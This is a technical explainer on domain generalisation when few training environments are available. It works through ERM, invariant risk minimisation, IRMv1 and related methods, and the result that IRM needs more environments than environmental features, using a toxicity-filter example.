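# Domain generalisation of classifiers when few training environments are available

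## What is a training environment, and why does it matter how many there are?

Domain generalisation is the problem of training a classifier on data from several sources so that it works on a source that supplied no training data. For example, a company that wants to flag abusive comments might collect comments from a newspaper's website, a gaming forum and a video site. Moderators mark each comment as abusive or acceptable, and engineers train a classifier on the whole collection. A fourth website, a forum for new parents, then starts using the classifier, although none of its comments were in the training data.

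Each of the four websites is an *environment*, meaning a source of data with its own distribution of inputs and labels. ("Domain", as in "domain generalisation", means the same thing.) In other applications, the environments are hospitals, camera traps or individual product reviewers. When the classifier is a safety filter, the environment it works in is also called a *platform*, which may be a social network, an app or the interface of an AI agent.

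An *invariant feature* of a comment has the same relation to the comment's label in every environment. For example, a threat to turn up at somebody's house is abuse on both the newspaper's site and the parents' forum. An *environmental feature* is one whose relation to the label changes between environments. Gamers use the word "trash" mostly to insult one another, while new parents use it mostly when they write about nappies. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) base their mathematical model in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* on this division. They avoid the more common term "spurious" because many researchers now apply it to any feature that correlates with the label without causing it, including features that the label itself causes. They also note that an environmental feature's correlation with the label can disappear in a new environment or, worse, reverse.

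Toxicity classifiers pick up features of this kind. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a collection of ten datasets with naturally occurring shifts, includes 448,000 comments on online news articles. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues tested a standard classifier on comments that mention particular demographic identities. Its accuracy was 92.2% on average but 56.0% on the worst combination of identity and label. This shows that a classifier that associates toxicity with mentions of a group can have high average accuracy and still do much worse on some comments. It doesn't test how well the classifier would work on a new website, because the same identities occur in the training comments.

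### Ordinary training and the formal problem

Ordinary training, or *empirical risk minimisation* (ERM), pools all the labelled examples and picks the classifier with the lowest average loss on them. For a classifier $f$, a loss function $\ell$ that measures the error on one example, and $N$ examples $(x_i, y_i)$ in the pool, ERM minimises

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell(f(x_i),y_i).$$

This sum doesn't include which website each comment came from. Suppose that 90% of the comments containing "trash" are abusive on two of the training sites and 60% on the third. If the three sites supply equal numbers of such comments, the pooled figure is 80%, and ERM treats the word as good evidence of abuse. On the parents' forum the figure might be 5%. The gap between 90% and 60% was evidence that the word is unreliable, but pooling discarded it. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) keeps the website labels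 and looks for features on which the same classifier is best at every site.

Let $\mathcal{E}_{\text{all}}$ be the set of all environments in which the classifier might have to work, and $\mathcal{E}_{\text{tr}}$ the finite subset from which there is training data. The *risk* $R^e(f)$ is the expected loss of $f$ on examples from environment $e$. Domain generalisation aims for low risk on the rest of $\mathcal{E}_{\text{all}}$ using data only from $\mathcal{E}_{\text{tr}}$. As Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) point out in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, this is hopeless unless something stays the same between the training environments and the new one, and methods differ mainly in what they assume stays the same.

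*Domain adaptation* is a related but easier problem, because the engineers have unlabelled data from the target during training. A week of comments from the parents' forum, even without the moderator's verdicts, would show them that "trash" tends to appear alongside mentions of nappies and bins. In domain generalisation they have no data from the target, so the classifier has to work from the first comment posted there.

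### Most environments, or the worst one

Much of the disagreement about how many environments are enough arises because writers use "low risk on the rest" to mean two different things.

One reading supposes a population of environments, with a probability distribution $Q$ over them, and asks for low risk on average:

$$\min_f \; \mathbb{E}_{e\sim Q}\,R^e(f).$$

The other asks for low risk in whichever environment is worst for the classifier:

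$$\min_f \; \max_{e\in\mathcal{E}_{\text{all}}} R^e(f).$$

A classifier's average error across environments can be a poor guide to its error in any one of them. Dwork, Hu and Shao (2025), in *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?*, give the example of a classifier with an average error of 0.25 that makes no mistakes in three quarters of the environments and gets every case wrong in the rest. The manager of a website in that remaining quarter would be better off without the classifier. Tsibulsky, Nevo and Shalit (2025), in *Set Valued Predictions For Robust Domain Generalization*, similarly argue that a medical diagnostic system needs to be reliable for every new patient. In their example, each patient is an environment, with records from several visits.

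Eastwood, Robey and colleagues (2022), in *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization*, note that the worst-case problem cannot be solved from a finite set of environments without restricting how environments may differ. If any fourth website is allowed, it could be one where every pattern learned from the first three is wrong. Even with a restriction, guarding against the worst case can make a classifier too conservative. Tsibulsky and colleagues mention a diagnostic system that is 60% accurate in every population, which makes it stable but not very useful.

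Several authors therefore aim between the two. Dwork and colleagues fix a tolerable error $\tau$ and ask that the classifier stay within it in nearly all environments:

$$\Pr_{e\sim Q}\left[R^e(f)\le\tau\right]\ge 1-\gamma,$$

where $\gamma$ is the share of environments in which failure is acceptable. Eastwood and colleagues turn the same idea round. They fix the share of environments to protect, $\alpha$, and make the risk that holds across that share as small as possible. At $\alpha=1$ their goal is in effect the worst case again.

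If one knows how widely the risk varies between environments, the average also gives a limit on the risk in most of them. *Finding lost DG* (Li, Gouk and Hospedales, 2022) calculates this limit with a standard probability inequality. If the mean error is 10% and its standard deviation across environments is 5 percentage points, the error in a newly drawn environment is at most 25% with a probability of at least 90%. But this standard deviation describes the whole population of environments, and three websites give only a very rough estimate of it.

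IRM belongs with the worst-case goal. Rosenfeld and colleagues say they want a classifier that works however the environmental features behave, not just one with low expected risk over environments, which they think ERM already delivers. A firm that sells one moderation filter to several hundred websites may sensibly aim for it to work on nearly all of them. The worst case matters more when people are trying to get past the filter, since they will look for the setting where it is weakest.

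### A million comments, three observations

Data in this problem arise in two steps, first an environment and then examples from within it. *Extending Rademacher Complexity-Based Generalization Theory to Domain Generalization* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes each environment as a single point in a space of environments, with the training environments in the role that single examples play in ordinary learning. On this view, the company with three websites has a training set of size three for learning how websites differ, which is what it most needs to know. More comments from the gaming forum will show very precisely how gamers use "trash" but will provide no information about parents.

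Li and colleagues put the two steps into one inequality. With $m$ training environments, $n$ examples from each, and errors on a scale from 0 to 1, the average risk on unseen environments exceeds the average training loss by at most

$$2\mathcal{R}_{mn}+2\mathcal{R}_{m}+3\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2mn}}+3\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2m}}$$

with a probability of at least $1-2\delta$. The two $\mathcal{R}$ terms measure how flexible the class of classifiers is, that is, how readily it could fit pure noise in $mn$ examples or in $m$ environments. The square roots measure the luck of the draw. One of them shrinks as the total number of examples grows. The other contains only $m$.

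With a million comments from three websites and a confidence of 90%, the square root that includes the number of examples is about 0.004, and the one that depends only on the number of environments is about 2.35. Error can't exceed 1, so the bound is uninformative. With a billion comments from the same three sites, the first term falls to about 0.0001 and the second doesn't change. Reducing the second to 0.1 would take roughly 1,660 websites. The guarantee is therefore limited by the number of environments, not the number of examples. A real classifier may do far better than the guarantee, because the inequality has to hold for any population of environments.

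Suppose 1,000 properties of a comment are each equally likely to point towards or away from abuse at any given website, independently of the other sites. With three sites, about 250 of these properties will point the same way at every site by chance. They will look like stable signals but are worthless for predicting abuse at other sites. Collecting more comments from the same three sites won't rule them out, because they really do agree there. With ten sites, about two would remain.

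Theorists often separate a shortage of environments from a shortage of data by assuming that only one exists. Rosenfeld and colleagues and *Iterative Feature Matching* (2021) both assume unlimited data from each environment, so any remaining failure must come from having few environments. Dwork and colleagues call the required number of environments *domain sample complexity*, to distinguish it from the required number of data points. This number depends on how much the environments differ. For example, a few websites would be enough if all websites were nearly alike.

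Real datasets can have many examples but few environments. One dataset in the WILDS collection has 455,954 image patches of lymph-node tissue from only five hospitals. A classifier trained in the ordinary way reached 93.2% accuracy on new patches from its training hospitals and 70.3% on patches from a hospital it had not trained on. Part of that drop could be because the new hospital's slides are harder to read, since the two scores come from different hospitals. Repeated training runs also varied by several points. A gap can remain even with many training environments. The training photographs in the WILDS wildlife dataset come from more than 200 camera traps, but the classifier's macro F1, a score that gives rare species the same weight as common ones, still fell from 47.0 to 31.0 at new cameras.

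Counting environments also takes judgement, because the number depends on which kind of change the classifier must handle. Koh and colleagues include a dataset of wheat photographs in which the training photographs come from 18 sessions in five countries and the test photographs come from other countries. For predicting whether a detector will work in a new country, this dataset provides only five observations of how countries differ, despite the 18 sessions. Similarly, an engineer who splits one website's archive into twelve monthly batches has twelve environments for studying change over time but only one for studying differences between websites. The guarantees above also assume that the environments are independent random draws from the population in question, but companies usually take their data from wherever they can get it. Three forums with the same owner and moderators may count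 as fewer than three environments.

### What can change between environments

Environments can differ in several ways, which call for different remedies. Let $p(x,y)$ be the joint distribution of inputs $x$ and labels $y$. It factors as $p(x)\,p(y\mid x)$, the distribution of inputs times the distribution of labels given the input, or as $p(y)\,p(x\mid y)$, the class frequencies times the distribution of inputs within each class. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) describes the standard kinds of shift as a change in one of these factors while the other factor in the same product stays fixed.

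In *covariate shift*, the distribution of inputs changes but $p(y\mid x)$ does not. Comments on the parents' forum are about sleep and feeding instead of games, but a given comment would get the same label on either site. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) gives training on one social media platform and testing on another as its example of covariate shift.

In *label shift*, also called prior probability shift, the class frequencies change while the distribution of comments within each class stays the same. This can make a filter's flags much less reliable. For example, a filter might catch 90% of abusive comments and wrongly flag 5% of acceptable ones. On a site where one comment in five is abusive, 82% of its flags are correct. On a site where one in fifty is abusive, only 27% are, even though the filter and the style of abuse are the same. The model of Rosenfeld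 and colleagues leaves out label shift because it gives every environment the same class frequencies, which is unlikely to be true of real websites.

In *concept shift*, the relation between input and label, $p(y\mid x)$, changes. According to *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020), Moreno-Torres and colleagues, who organised the field's terminology in 2012, considered it the hardest kind of shift. Test beds differ in whether they include it. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared methods on seven image datasets, and in six of them the environment changes how the images look but probably not their correct labels. The exception is Colored MNIST, an artificial set of tinted handwritten digits, where the environment changes the relation between image and label.

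Moves between real websites probably mix all three. Li and colleagues allow for this and let the inputs and the input-label relation change together.

Moderation classifiers can face two kinds of concept shift. In the first, the relation between one feature and the label changes while another stays stable. If "trash" stops signalling abuse but threats still do, a classifier that relied on threats would still work. Researchers designed invariance methods for this situation. In the second kind, the rules change. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) describes a shift in the threshold above which a case counts as positive, as happens between websites that tolerate different degrees of rudeness. If the parents' forum forbids mild sarcasm that the other three sites allow, identical comments have different correct labels, and even the severity of an insult no longer has a fixed relation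 to the label. Engineers could learn from additional training websites that these thresholds vary, but to find the parents' forum's threshold they would need its written policy or some comments that its moderators have judged.

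## How does invariant risk minimisation try to find the stable signal?

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) grew out of a method for finding causes. If moderators remove a comment because it contains a threat, the threat is a direct cause of the label. A website with different users and topics may have more threats or fewer, but moderators there still remove them. The word "trash" isn't itself a reason for removal, so its relation to the label can differ between sites. Conversely, if a set of features predicts the label in the same way in every environment, that is some evidence that the set contains the label's causes.

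### Invariant causal prediction

Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, turned this reasoning into a statistical procedure. They assume that there is a set $S^*$ of input variables for which

$$Y^e=\mu+X^e\gamma^*+\varepsilon^e$$

in every environment $e$. The weights $\gamma^*$ are the same everywhere and are non-zero only for variables in $S^*$. The noise $\varepsilon^e$ is independent of those variables and has the same distribution everywhere. The distribution of the inputs may change in any way. In a linear causal model, the direct causes of the label satisfy this assumption as long as the environments don't interfere with the label itself and no hidden variable affects both the label and its causes.

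For every subset of the input variables, the procedure tests whether a regression on that subset has the same coefficients and error distribution in all environments. It returns only the variables that appear in every subset that passes. If each test has a 5% chance of wrongly rejecting a true hypothesis, $S^*$ passes with a probability of at least 95%. Whenever $S^*$ passes, the output contains only variables in $S^*$, so the output includes a false cause at most 5% of the time.

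Peters and colleagues illustrate the test with data from gene-knockout experiments. One gene's activity varied more when experimenters had knocked out other genes than when they had not, so the empty set of predictors fails the test. With a second gene's activity as a predictor, the remaining differences are no longer significant, which makes the second gene a plausible cause.

The guarantee holds for any number of environments because the procedure is allowed to return no causes. With one environment there is nothing to compare, so the empty set passes and the procedure returns no causes. Additional environments can only add to the causes it can identify. For linear models with Gaussian noise, Peters and colleagues prove that a separate intervention on each input variable is enough to identify all the causes. One additional environment is also enough if it randomly disturbs the noise in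 all the input variables at once.

This procedure doesn't suit text or images. Twenty variables already have more than a million subsets. The inputs must also be possible causes of the label, and a single pixel or character usually isn't one.

### What IRM assumes instead

In *Invariant Risk Minimization*, Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) proposed learning the stable features instead of searching through a list of them. They explain the aim with a small numerical example. A cause $X_1$ has variance $\sigma^2$, and the label $Y$ is $X_1$ plus noise of the same variance. A second variable $X_2$ is an effect of the label, equal to $Y$ plus noise of variance 1. The two training environments have $\sigma^2=10$ and $\sigma^2=20$.

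A regression on both variables gives $X_2$ a weight of $\sigma^2/(\sigma^2+1)$, which is 0.91 in one environment and 0.95 in the other. It relies on $X_2$ because $X_2$, an effect of the label, carries more information about the label than its cause, $X_1$, does. A regression on $X_1$ alone gives it a weight of 1 in both environments. If a new environment fixes $X_2$ at a million, the regression on both variables will be wrong by more than 900,000, while the regression on $X_1$ will work as before.

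Invariant causal prediction would reject even $X_1$ here, because the errors have a variance of 10 in one environment and 20 in the other. IRM requires only that the average label, given the chosen features, be the same in every environment, so the amount of noise may change. IRM also doesn't need a list of meaningful variables. In the linear setting that Arjovsky and colleagues analyse, the classifier receives a mixture of stable and unstable variables, and training has to separate them.

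IRM still assumes that stable features exist and that the training environments differ enough to expose the unstable ones. Two random halves of one website's archive have the same distribution, so they don't expose any unstable features. An unsuitable split can also destroy the stable relation. According to Peters and colleagues, data can safely be split by a variable that the label doesn't influence. An engineer could split comments by the month of posting, but not by the number of replies, because removing a comment stops people from replying to it.

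Arjovsky and colleagues expect invariance to help more when the label comes from something other than a person looking at the input, such as a biopsy result attached to an X-ray image. When people do label the input by looking at it, the paper argues, the relation between the whole input and the label is often stable, so ordinary training has a good chance of working. Moderators' verdicts on comments are mostly of this kind, at least when the websites have the same rules. A filter could still learn to rely on the word "trash", because unstable features are often simpler than the real reasons for a label, and a model with limited data tends to learn the simpler features.

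### The two-level problem

IRM divides the classifier into two parts. The *representation* $\Phi$ turns an input into features, and the classifier $w$ turns the features into a prediction. Training solves

$$\min_{\Phi,\,w}\ \sum_{e\in\mathcal{E}_{\text{tr}}}R^e(w\circ\Phi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad w\in\arg\min_{\bar w}R^e(\bar w\circ\Phi)\ \text{ for every } e\in\mathcal{E}_{\text{tr}}.$$

The sum on the left is the total loss over the training environments, much as in ordinary training. The condition on the right requires $w$ to be the best classifier on these features in each environment separately. If an engineer kept $\Phi$ and retrained $w$ on the gaming forum alone, the retrained classifier should be no better on that forum than the shared $w$.

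For the usual losses, the best classifier predicts the average label among inputs with the same features. If $\Phi$ keeps only whether a comment contains "trash", the best prediction for a comment with that word is 0.9 on the two websites where 90% of such comments are abusive, and 0.6 on the third, where 60% are. No single $w$ is best on all three, so the condition rules out this representation. If 95% of comments with a threat are abusive on every site, a $\Phi$ that keeps only whether a comment contains a threat could satisfy it.

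A representation that discards everything also meets the condition if the sites have the same share of abusive comments, but it predicts badly. The method therefore also minimises the total loss, which favours the most informative representation among those that meet the condition.

The problem has two levels because checking one candidate $\Phi$ means solving a separate optimisation problem in each environment. Doing this at every step of training a neural network would take a lot of computation.

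### From IRM to IRMv1

Arjovsky and colleagues replace the condition with a penalty that measures how far $w$ is from being the best classifier in each environment. An obvious measure, the distance between $w$ and the best classifier for that environment, works badly because gradient-based training can't reach the point where $\Phi$ is invariant. Suppose $\Phi$ passes on $X_2$ multiplied by a small number $c$. As $c$ shrinks towards zero, the best classifier needs an ever larger weight on $X_2$, so the penalty grows without limit, then drops to zero at exactly $c=0$, where $\Phi$ is invariant.

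The gradient of the loss with respect to $w$ avoids this problem. If $w$ is the best classifier in an environment, a small change to it doesn't reduce the loss there, so the gradient is zero. For a linear $w$ and a convex loss, a zero gradient also means that $w$ is the best. The squared norm of the gradient is therefore a smooth measure of how far $w$ is from the best.

One loophole remains. Training could halve every feature and double $w$, which leaves all predictions unchanged but makes the gradient penalty smaller. Repeating this would bring the penalty close to zero without making anything more invariant. Arjovsky and colleagues close the loophole by fixing $w$. They prove that, for linear predictors, fixing it to the single number 1 loses no generality. $\Phi$ then outputs the prediction itself, and the result is IRMv1:

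$$\min_{\Phi}\ \sum_{e\in\mathcal{E}_{\text{tr}}}\left[R^e(\Phi)+\lambda\left\|\nabla_{w|w=1}R^e(w\cdot\Phi)\right\|^2\right].$$

Here $w$ is a dummy multiplier that never changes. The gradient measures how the loss in one environment would change if all the scores there became slightly larger or smaller. If larger scores would reduce the loss on the newspaper's site and smaller scores would reduce it on the gaming forum, the classifier isn't optimal on either, and the penalty is positive. In practice, training estimates the gradient from small batches of data, and the square of a noisy estimate is too large on average. Arjovsky and colleagues remove this bias by multiplying the gradients from two separate batches instead of squaring one.

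The weight $\lambda$ sets how much extra training loss is acceptable in return for invariance. At $\lambda=0$, IRMv1 is ordinary training. As $\lambda$ grows, the solution approaches one where the gradient is zero in every environment.

### A worked example with two bits

*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) reduces the problem to two inputs and a label, each either $+1$ or $-1$. Both label values are equally likely. The first input agrees with the label 75% of the time in every environment. The second agrees 90% of the time in one training environment, 80% in the other and 10% in the test environment. The inputs are independent given the label. The loss is half the squared difference between prediction and label.

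Ordinary training (ERM) pools the two environments, and in the pool the second bit agrees with the label 85% of the time. When both bits are $+1$, the best prediction is the average label among such cases:

$$\frac{0.75\times0.85-0.25\times0.15}{0.75\times0.85+0.25\times0.15}\approx0.889.$$

When the first bit is $+1$ and the second is $-1$, the same calculation gives $-0.308$. The second bit therefore determines the sign of the prediction. IRM uses only the first bit. When that bit is $+1$, the label is $+1$ in 75% of cases and $-1$ in 25%, so the average label is 0.5.

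| Predictor | Prediction for $(+1,+1)$ | Prediction for $(+1,-1)$ | Loss, 90% environment | Loss, 80% environment | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.889 | −0.308 | 0.167 | 0.269 | 0.985 |
| IRM | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| Always zero | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Reversing both bits reverses the sign of each prediction. ERM has the lowest loss in both training environments, but in the test environment its predictions have the wrong sign 90% of the time, and its loss is almost twice that of always predicting zero. IRM is less accurate than ERM in training but performs no worse when the second bit reverses.

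The IRMv1 penalty measures differences between environments that cancel out when the data are pooled. With this loss, the gradient in an environment is the average of $(\Phi(X)-Y)\,\Phi(X)$. For the ERM predictor, it is about $-0.042$ in the 90% environment, where scaling the predictions up would reduce the loss, and $+0.042$ in the 80% environment, where scaling them down would. These gradients add up to zero, so ordinary training leaves the predictor unchanged. IRMv1 squares them before adding, which gives a penalty of about 0.0036. For the IRM predictor, both gradients are zero, so the penalty is also zero.

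The penalty is small compared with the losses, so $\lambda$ has to be large. The IRM predictor's total training loss is 0.314 higher than ERM's, and the ERM predictor has the better IRMv1 score at any $\lambda$ below about 87. Kamath and colleagues used a weight of one million when they ranked trained networks by this objective.

Two environments are enough here because only one environmental feature, the second bit, has to be ruled out, and it varies only in how often it agrees with the label. A representation groups the four possible inputs by treating some of them as the same. Kamath and colleagues calculated the average label for all fifteen groups that a representation could form. Whenever this average depends on the second bit's agreement rate, it differs between any two rates, so two environments are enough to detect every unstable group. Only three kinds of representation avoid unstable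 groups: one that discards everything, one that keeps the first bit, and one that keeps only whether the two bits match. Keeping the first bit is the best choice because the other two lead to a prediction of zero.

A similar argument works for IRMv1. For any fixed predictor, the gradient is a linear function of the second bit's agreement rate. If the gradient is zero in two environments with different agreement rates, it is zero at every rate, so a third training environment would add no information. Two environments are generally too few when many environmental features vary in different ways. A zero gradient is also a weaker condition than the one in IRM, and with other agreement rates IRMv1 can produce a predictor that relies on the second bit.

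### Colored MNIST

The two-bit example simplifies *Colored MNIST*, the experiment Arjovsky and colleagues used to introduce IRM. They gave images of the digits 0 to 4 one label and images of 5 to 9 the other, then flipped a quarter of the labels at random, so the digit's shape predicts the label at most 75% of the time. They coloured each image red or green so that colour matched the label 80% of the time in one training environment, 90% in the other and 10% in the test environment. A neural network had to find the digit's shape in the pixels, whereas the two-bit version provides the shape directly.

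Over ten runs, ordinary training averaged 87.4% accuracy in the training environments and 17.1% in the test environment. IRMv1 averaged 70.8% and 66.9%. A network trained in the ordinary way on grey images, which couldn't use colour, averaged 73.5% and 73.0%. IRMv1 had thus learned to mostly ignore colour without any instruction about which feature was unreliable.

However, the comparison gave IRMv1 an advantage. Kamath and colleagues point out that Arjovsky and colleagues chose IRMv1's settings, including $\lambda$, partly by accuracy in the test environment, and chose the settings for ordinary training arbitrarily. The 66.9% shows that good settings exist, but an engineer would have to find them without test data. Kamath and colleagues repeated the experiment with squared loss and 100 random choices of settings. IRMv1 still had a clearly lower test loss than ordinary training. But when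 they used only the training environments to choose among the networks, the chosen network did notably worse in the test environment than always predicting zero.

### Related methods

Other methods use environment labels too, but they require something different of the classifier. *Group DRO*, short for distributionally robust optimisation, minimises the loss in the worst training environment:

$$\min_f\ \max_{e\in\mathcal{E}_{\text{tr}}}R^e(f).$$

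Arjovsky and colleagues show that, under mild conditions, group DRO's solution also satisfies the first-order condition for minimising a weighted average of the training losses. Group DRO is therefore in effect ordinary training with more weight on the hard environments, and it doesn't seek invariance. In the two-bit example, all the weight goes to the 80% environment. The second bit still determines the sign of the prediction, and the test loss is 0.834, better than ERM's but well above that of always predicting zero. Group DRO protects against new mixtures of the training environments. In the example with $\sigma^2$, it works well for values between those seen in training, while IRM works for all values.

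*Distribution matching* does seek a kind of invariance, but in the features alone and not in their relation to the label. CORAL, short for correlation alignment, adds a penalty for each pair of environments,

$$\frac{1}{4d^2}\left\|C^e-C^{e'}\right\|_F^2,$$

where $C^e$ is the covariance matrix of the $d$ features in environment $e$ and the norm adds up the squared differences between entries. Some versions also match the averages of the features. *Adversarial matching* uses a second network $D$ that tries to identify the environment from the features:

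$$\min_{\Phi,\,w}\ \max_{D}\ \sum_{e\in\mathcal{E}_{\text{tr}}}\Big(R^e(w\circ\Phi)+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log D_e(\Phi(X^e))\big]\Big).$$

Here $D_e$ is the probability that $D$ assigns to the correct environment. Training adjusts $D$ to raise this probability and $\Phi$ to lower it, until the features no longer indicate which environment an example came from.

Matching can remove the wrong information. In the two-bit example, the second bit is $+1$ half the time in both training environments, so a representation that keeps only this bit matches perfectly. An exact matching method would choose it over one that keeps only the first bit because its training loss is lower, but its test loss is 1.305, worse than ERM's. Label shift causes a different problem. Arjovsky and colleagues explain that if the features have the same distribution in every environment, so do the predictions. Suppose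 one comment in five is abusive on one site and one in fifty on another. A filter that flags a fifth of the comments on both sites will be wrong about at least nine in ten of those it flags on the second. Matching the features separately within each class avoids this problem and would also work on Colored MNIST, but it can fail if the mix of digits changes between environments.

*V-REx*, short for variance risk extrapolation, seeks equal losses. For a weight $\beta$, it minimises

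$$\sum_{e\in\mathcal{E}_{\text{tr}}}R^e(f)+\beta\,\mathrm{Var}_e\big(R^e(f)\big).$$

Krueger and colleagues (2020), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)*, prove that this objective grows without limit as $\beta$ does, for any classifier whose training losses are unequal. In the two-bit example, a large enough $\beta$ leads to nearly the same predictor as IRM, since relying on the second bit makes the losses differ. According to *Towards out of distribution generalization for problems in mechanics* (2022), Krueger and colleagues argue that V-REx also copes with covariate shift, where IRM can easily fail. Xie, Ye and colleagues (2020), in *Risk Variance Penalization*, object that V-REx lacks a theoretical justification and propose a slightly different penalty, which in their experiments finds an invariant predictor under certain conditions.

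However, a predictor can rely on a stable relation to the label and still have different losses in different environments. In the example with $\sigma^2$, the predictor that uses only the cause has a mean squared error of 10 in one environment and 20 in the other, so V-REx penalises it although it is the right one. Similarly, if abusive comments are harder to recognise on the gaming forum than on the newspaper's site, a large $\beta$ may equalise the losses by making the filter worse on the newspaper's site.

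## How many environments does invariant risk minimisation need?

The two-bit example had only one environmental feature, but comments on real websites probably have many. Rosenfeld and colleagues prove, for a simple model of the data, that IRM needs more environments than there are environmental features. Otherwise, even the exact solution to IRM relies on features that can mislead the classifier in new environments, so better optimisation would not help.

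### The model

Each example starts with its label $y$, which is $+1$ (abusive, say) with probability $\eta$ and $-1$ otherwise. A vector $z_c$ holds $d_c$ invariant features and a vector $z_e$ holds $d_e$ environmental ones. Given the label, both are Gaussian:

$$z_c\sim\mathcal{N}(y\mu_c,\ \sigma_c^2 I),\qquad z_e\sim\mathcal{N}(y\mu_e,\ \sigma_e^2 I).$$

In every environment, the invariant features of abusive comments scatter around $\mu_c$, and those of acceptable comments around $-\mu_c$. The environmental features have a mean $\mu_e$ and variance $\sigma_e^2$ that depend on the environment. The identity matrix $I$ means that features are uncorrelated within a class and that all environmental features on a site have the same variance.

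The classifier doesn't receive these features separately. In the linear version of the model, each entry of the input $x$ is a weighted sum of the features, and the features can be recovered from $x$. A linear representation then has the form $\Phi(x)=Az_c+Bz_e$ for some matrices $A$ and $B$. IRM succeeds if it learns a representation with $B=0$ that keeps all the invariant features.

For Gaussian features like these, the best classifier is linear, and the best weight on a feature is twice its mean divided by its variance. The optimal invariant predictor therefore has weights $2\mu_c/\sigma_c^2$ on the invariant features, zero on the environmental ones, and a constant $\beta_0=\log\frac{\eta}{1-\eta}$ that accounts for the class frequencies. The best weight on an environmental feature usually differs between environments.

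### The threshold

Theorem 5.1 of Rosenfeld and colleagues assumes $E$ training environments with infinite data from each. If $E>d_e$, then under two conditions on the means and variances, every linear representation that satisfies IRM's constraint and is of any use for prediction has $B=0$. If $E\le d_e$ and the environmental means are linearly independent, some representation with $B\neq0$ also satisfies the constraint and has a lower training loss than the optimal invariant predictor. Rosenfeld and colleagues therefore conclude that the optimal invariant predictor solves the IRM problem if and only if $E>d_e$.

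An example with two environmental features shows how this happens. The invariant feature is a score for threats, with mean 1. The environmental features are scores for the words "trash" and "sheep", the second of which is an insult among the newspaper's readers. All variances are 1, and half of the comments are abusive. The environmental features have means $(2,0)$ on the gaming forum and $(0,2)$ on the newspaper's site.

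The best weight on "trash" is 4 on the gaming forum and 0 on the newspaper's site, so IRM's constraint rules out using "trash" alone. It rules out using "sheep" alone for the same reason. But the constraint allows the sum of the two scores. When the sum is divided by $\sqrt2$ to keep its variance at 1, its mean is $\sqrt2$ on both sites, so its best weight is $2\sqrt2$ on both.

| Features used | Accuracy on both training sites | New site, mean $(-2,0)$ | New site, mean $(1,-1)$ |
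|---|---|---|---|
| Threats only | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| Threats and the sum | 95.8% | 28.2% | 71.8% |
| The sum only | 92.1% | 7.9% | 50.0% |

The figures follow from the normal distribution. With the best weights, the classifier in the middle row decides by the sign of the threat score plus $\sqrt2$ times the rescaled sum. For an abusive comment on a training site, this total has a mean of $1+2=3$ and a standard deviation of $\sqrt3$, so it is positive, and the classifier is right, 95.8% of the time. On a parents' forum where "trash" appears mainly in acceptable comments, with environmental mean $(-2,0)$, the total has a mean of $1-2=-1$, and the classifier is right only 28.2% of the time.

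IRM selects the middle row because it has the lowest training loss that the constraint allows. Ordinary training produces the same classifier, because the two sites are mirror images of each other and the pooled loss is therefore lowest when both words have equal weight. Group DRO gives the same answer for the same reason. V-REx does too, because the classifier's loss is the same on both sites, so the variance penalty is zero. Matching the features within each class doesn't help either, since the sum has the same distribution in each class on both sites.

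A third training site with mean $(1,-1)$ solves the problem. The sum has a mean of 0 there, so its best weight is 0 instead of $2\sqrt2$, and the constraint rules it out. The constraint also rules out every other mixture of the two words except zero. When all the variances are equal, a mixture meets the constraint only if its mean is the same on every site, and only the zero mixture has the same mean on all three. A third site with mean $(1,1)$ would be useless, because it lies halfway between the first two and the sum has a mean of $\sqrt2$ there as well.

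### Counting equations

The general proof works by counting equations and unknowns. To build a misleading feature, one looks for a direction $p$ in the space of environmental features such that

$$p^{\top}\mu_e=\sigma_e^2\,\tilde\mu\quad\text{for every training environment } e,$$

where $\tilde\mu$ is a constant. The feature $p^\top z_e$ then has a best weight of $2\tilde\mu$ in every training environment, although its distribution may differ between them. The direction $p$ has $d_e$ unknown entries, and each environment adds one equation. As long as there are no more equations than unknowns and the means are linearly independent, a solution exists.

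Arjovsky and colleagues treat each environment's condition as a surface in the space of linear predictors of a $d$-dimensional input, so $m$ environments leave an intersection with at least $d-m$ dimensions. In the example with threats and two words, a predictor is a point in three-dimensional space, with one coordinate for each weight. The condition is that rescaling all the weights together wouldn't reduce the loss. The predictors that satisfy it form one sphere for the gaming forum and another for the newspaper's site, and the two spheres intersect in a circle. Accuracy on the circle increases with distance from the origin, and the farthest point is $(2,2,2)$, the classifier that uses threats and the sum. Adding a third site with mean $(1,-1)$ leaves only two points of the circle, the predictor with all weights zero and the optimal invariant predictor, $(2,0,0)$.

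The guarantee for $E>d_e$ has two conditions. First, the means must be in general position, which for three sites and two environmental features means that they don't lie on one line. The site with mean $(1,1)$ violates this condition. Second, a certain ratio, calculated from the means and variances, must not be the same for every environment. Rosenfeld and colleagues describe both conditions as mild, but the second can't hold with exactly $d_e+1$ environments, because the ratio is then always the same. This doesn't matter when the variances are equal, as in the example with two words.

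When the variances differ between environments, IRM can select a classifier that uses environmental features even if there are more environments than environmental features. Suppose there is one environmental feature, with mean 1 and variance 1 on one site, and mean 2 and variance 3 on the other. The invariant feature has mean 1 and variance 1 on both. Adding 0.414 times the environmental feature to the invariant one gives a combined feature whose best weight is 2.41 on both sites. The resulting classifier is right 90% of the time on one site and 93% on the other, compared with 84% for the invariant feature alone, so IRM would select it. A third environment generally removes this solution. The safe count is therefore $d_e+2$ when the variances differ. One more site makes little difference when $d_e$ is in the hundreds, but it would matter to a company with only three sites.

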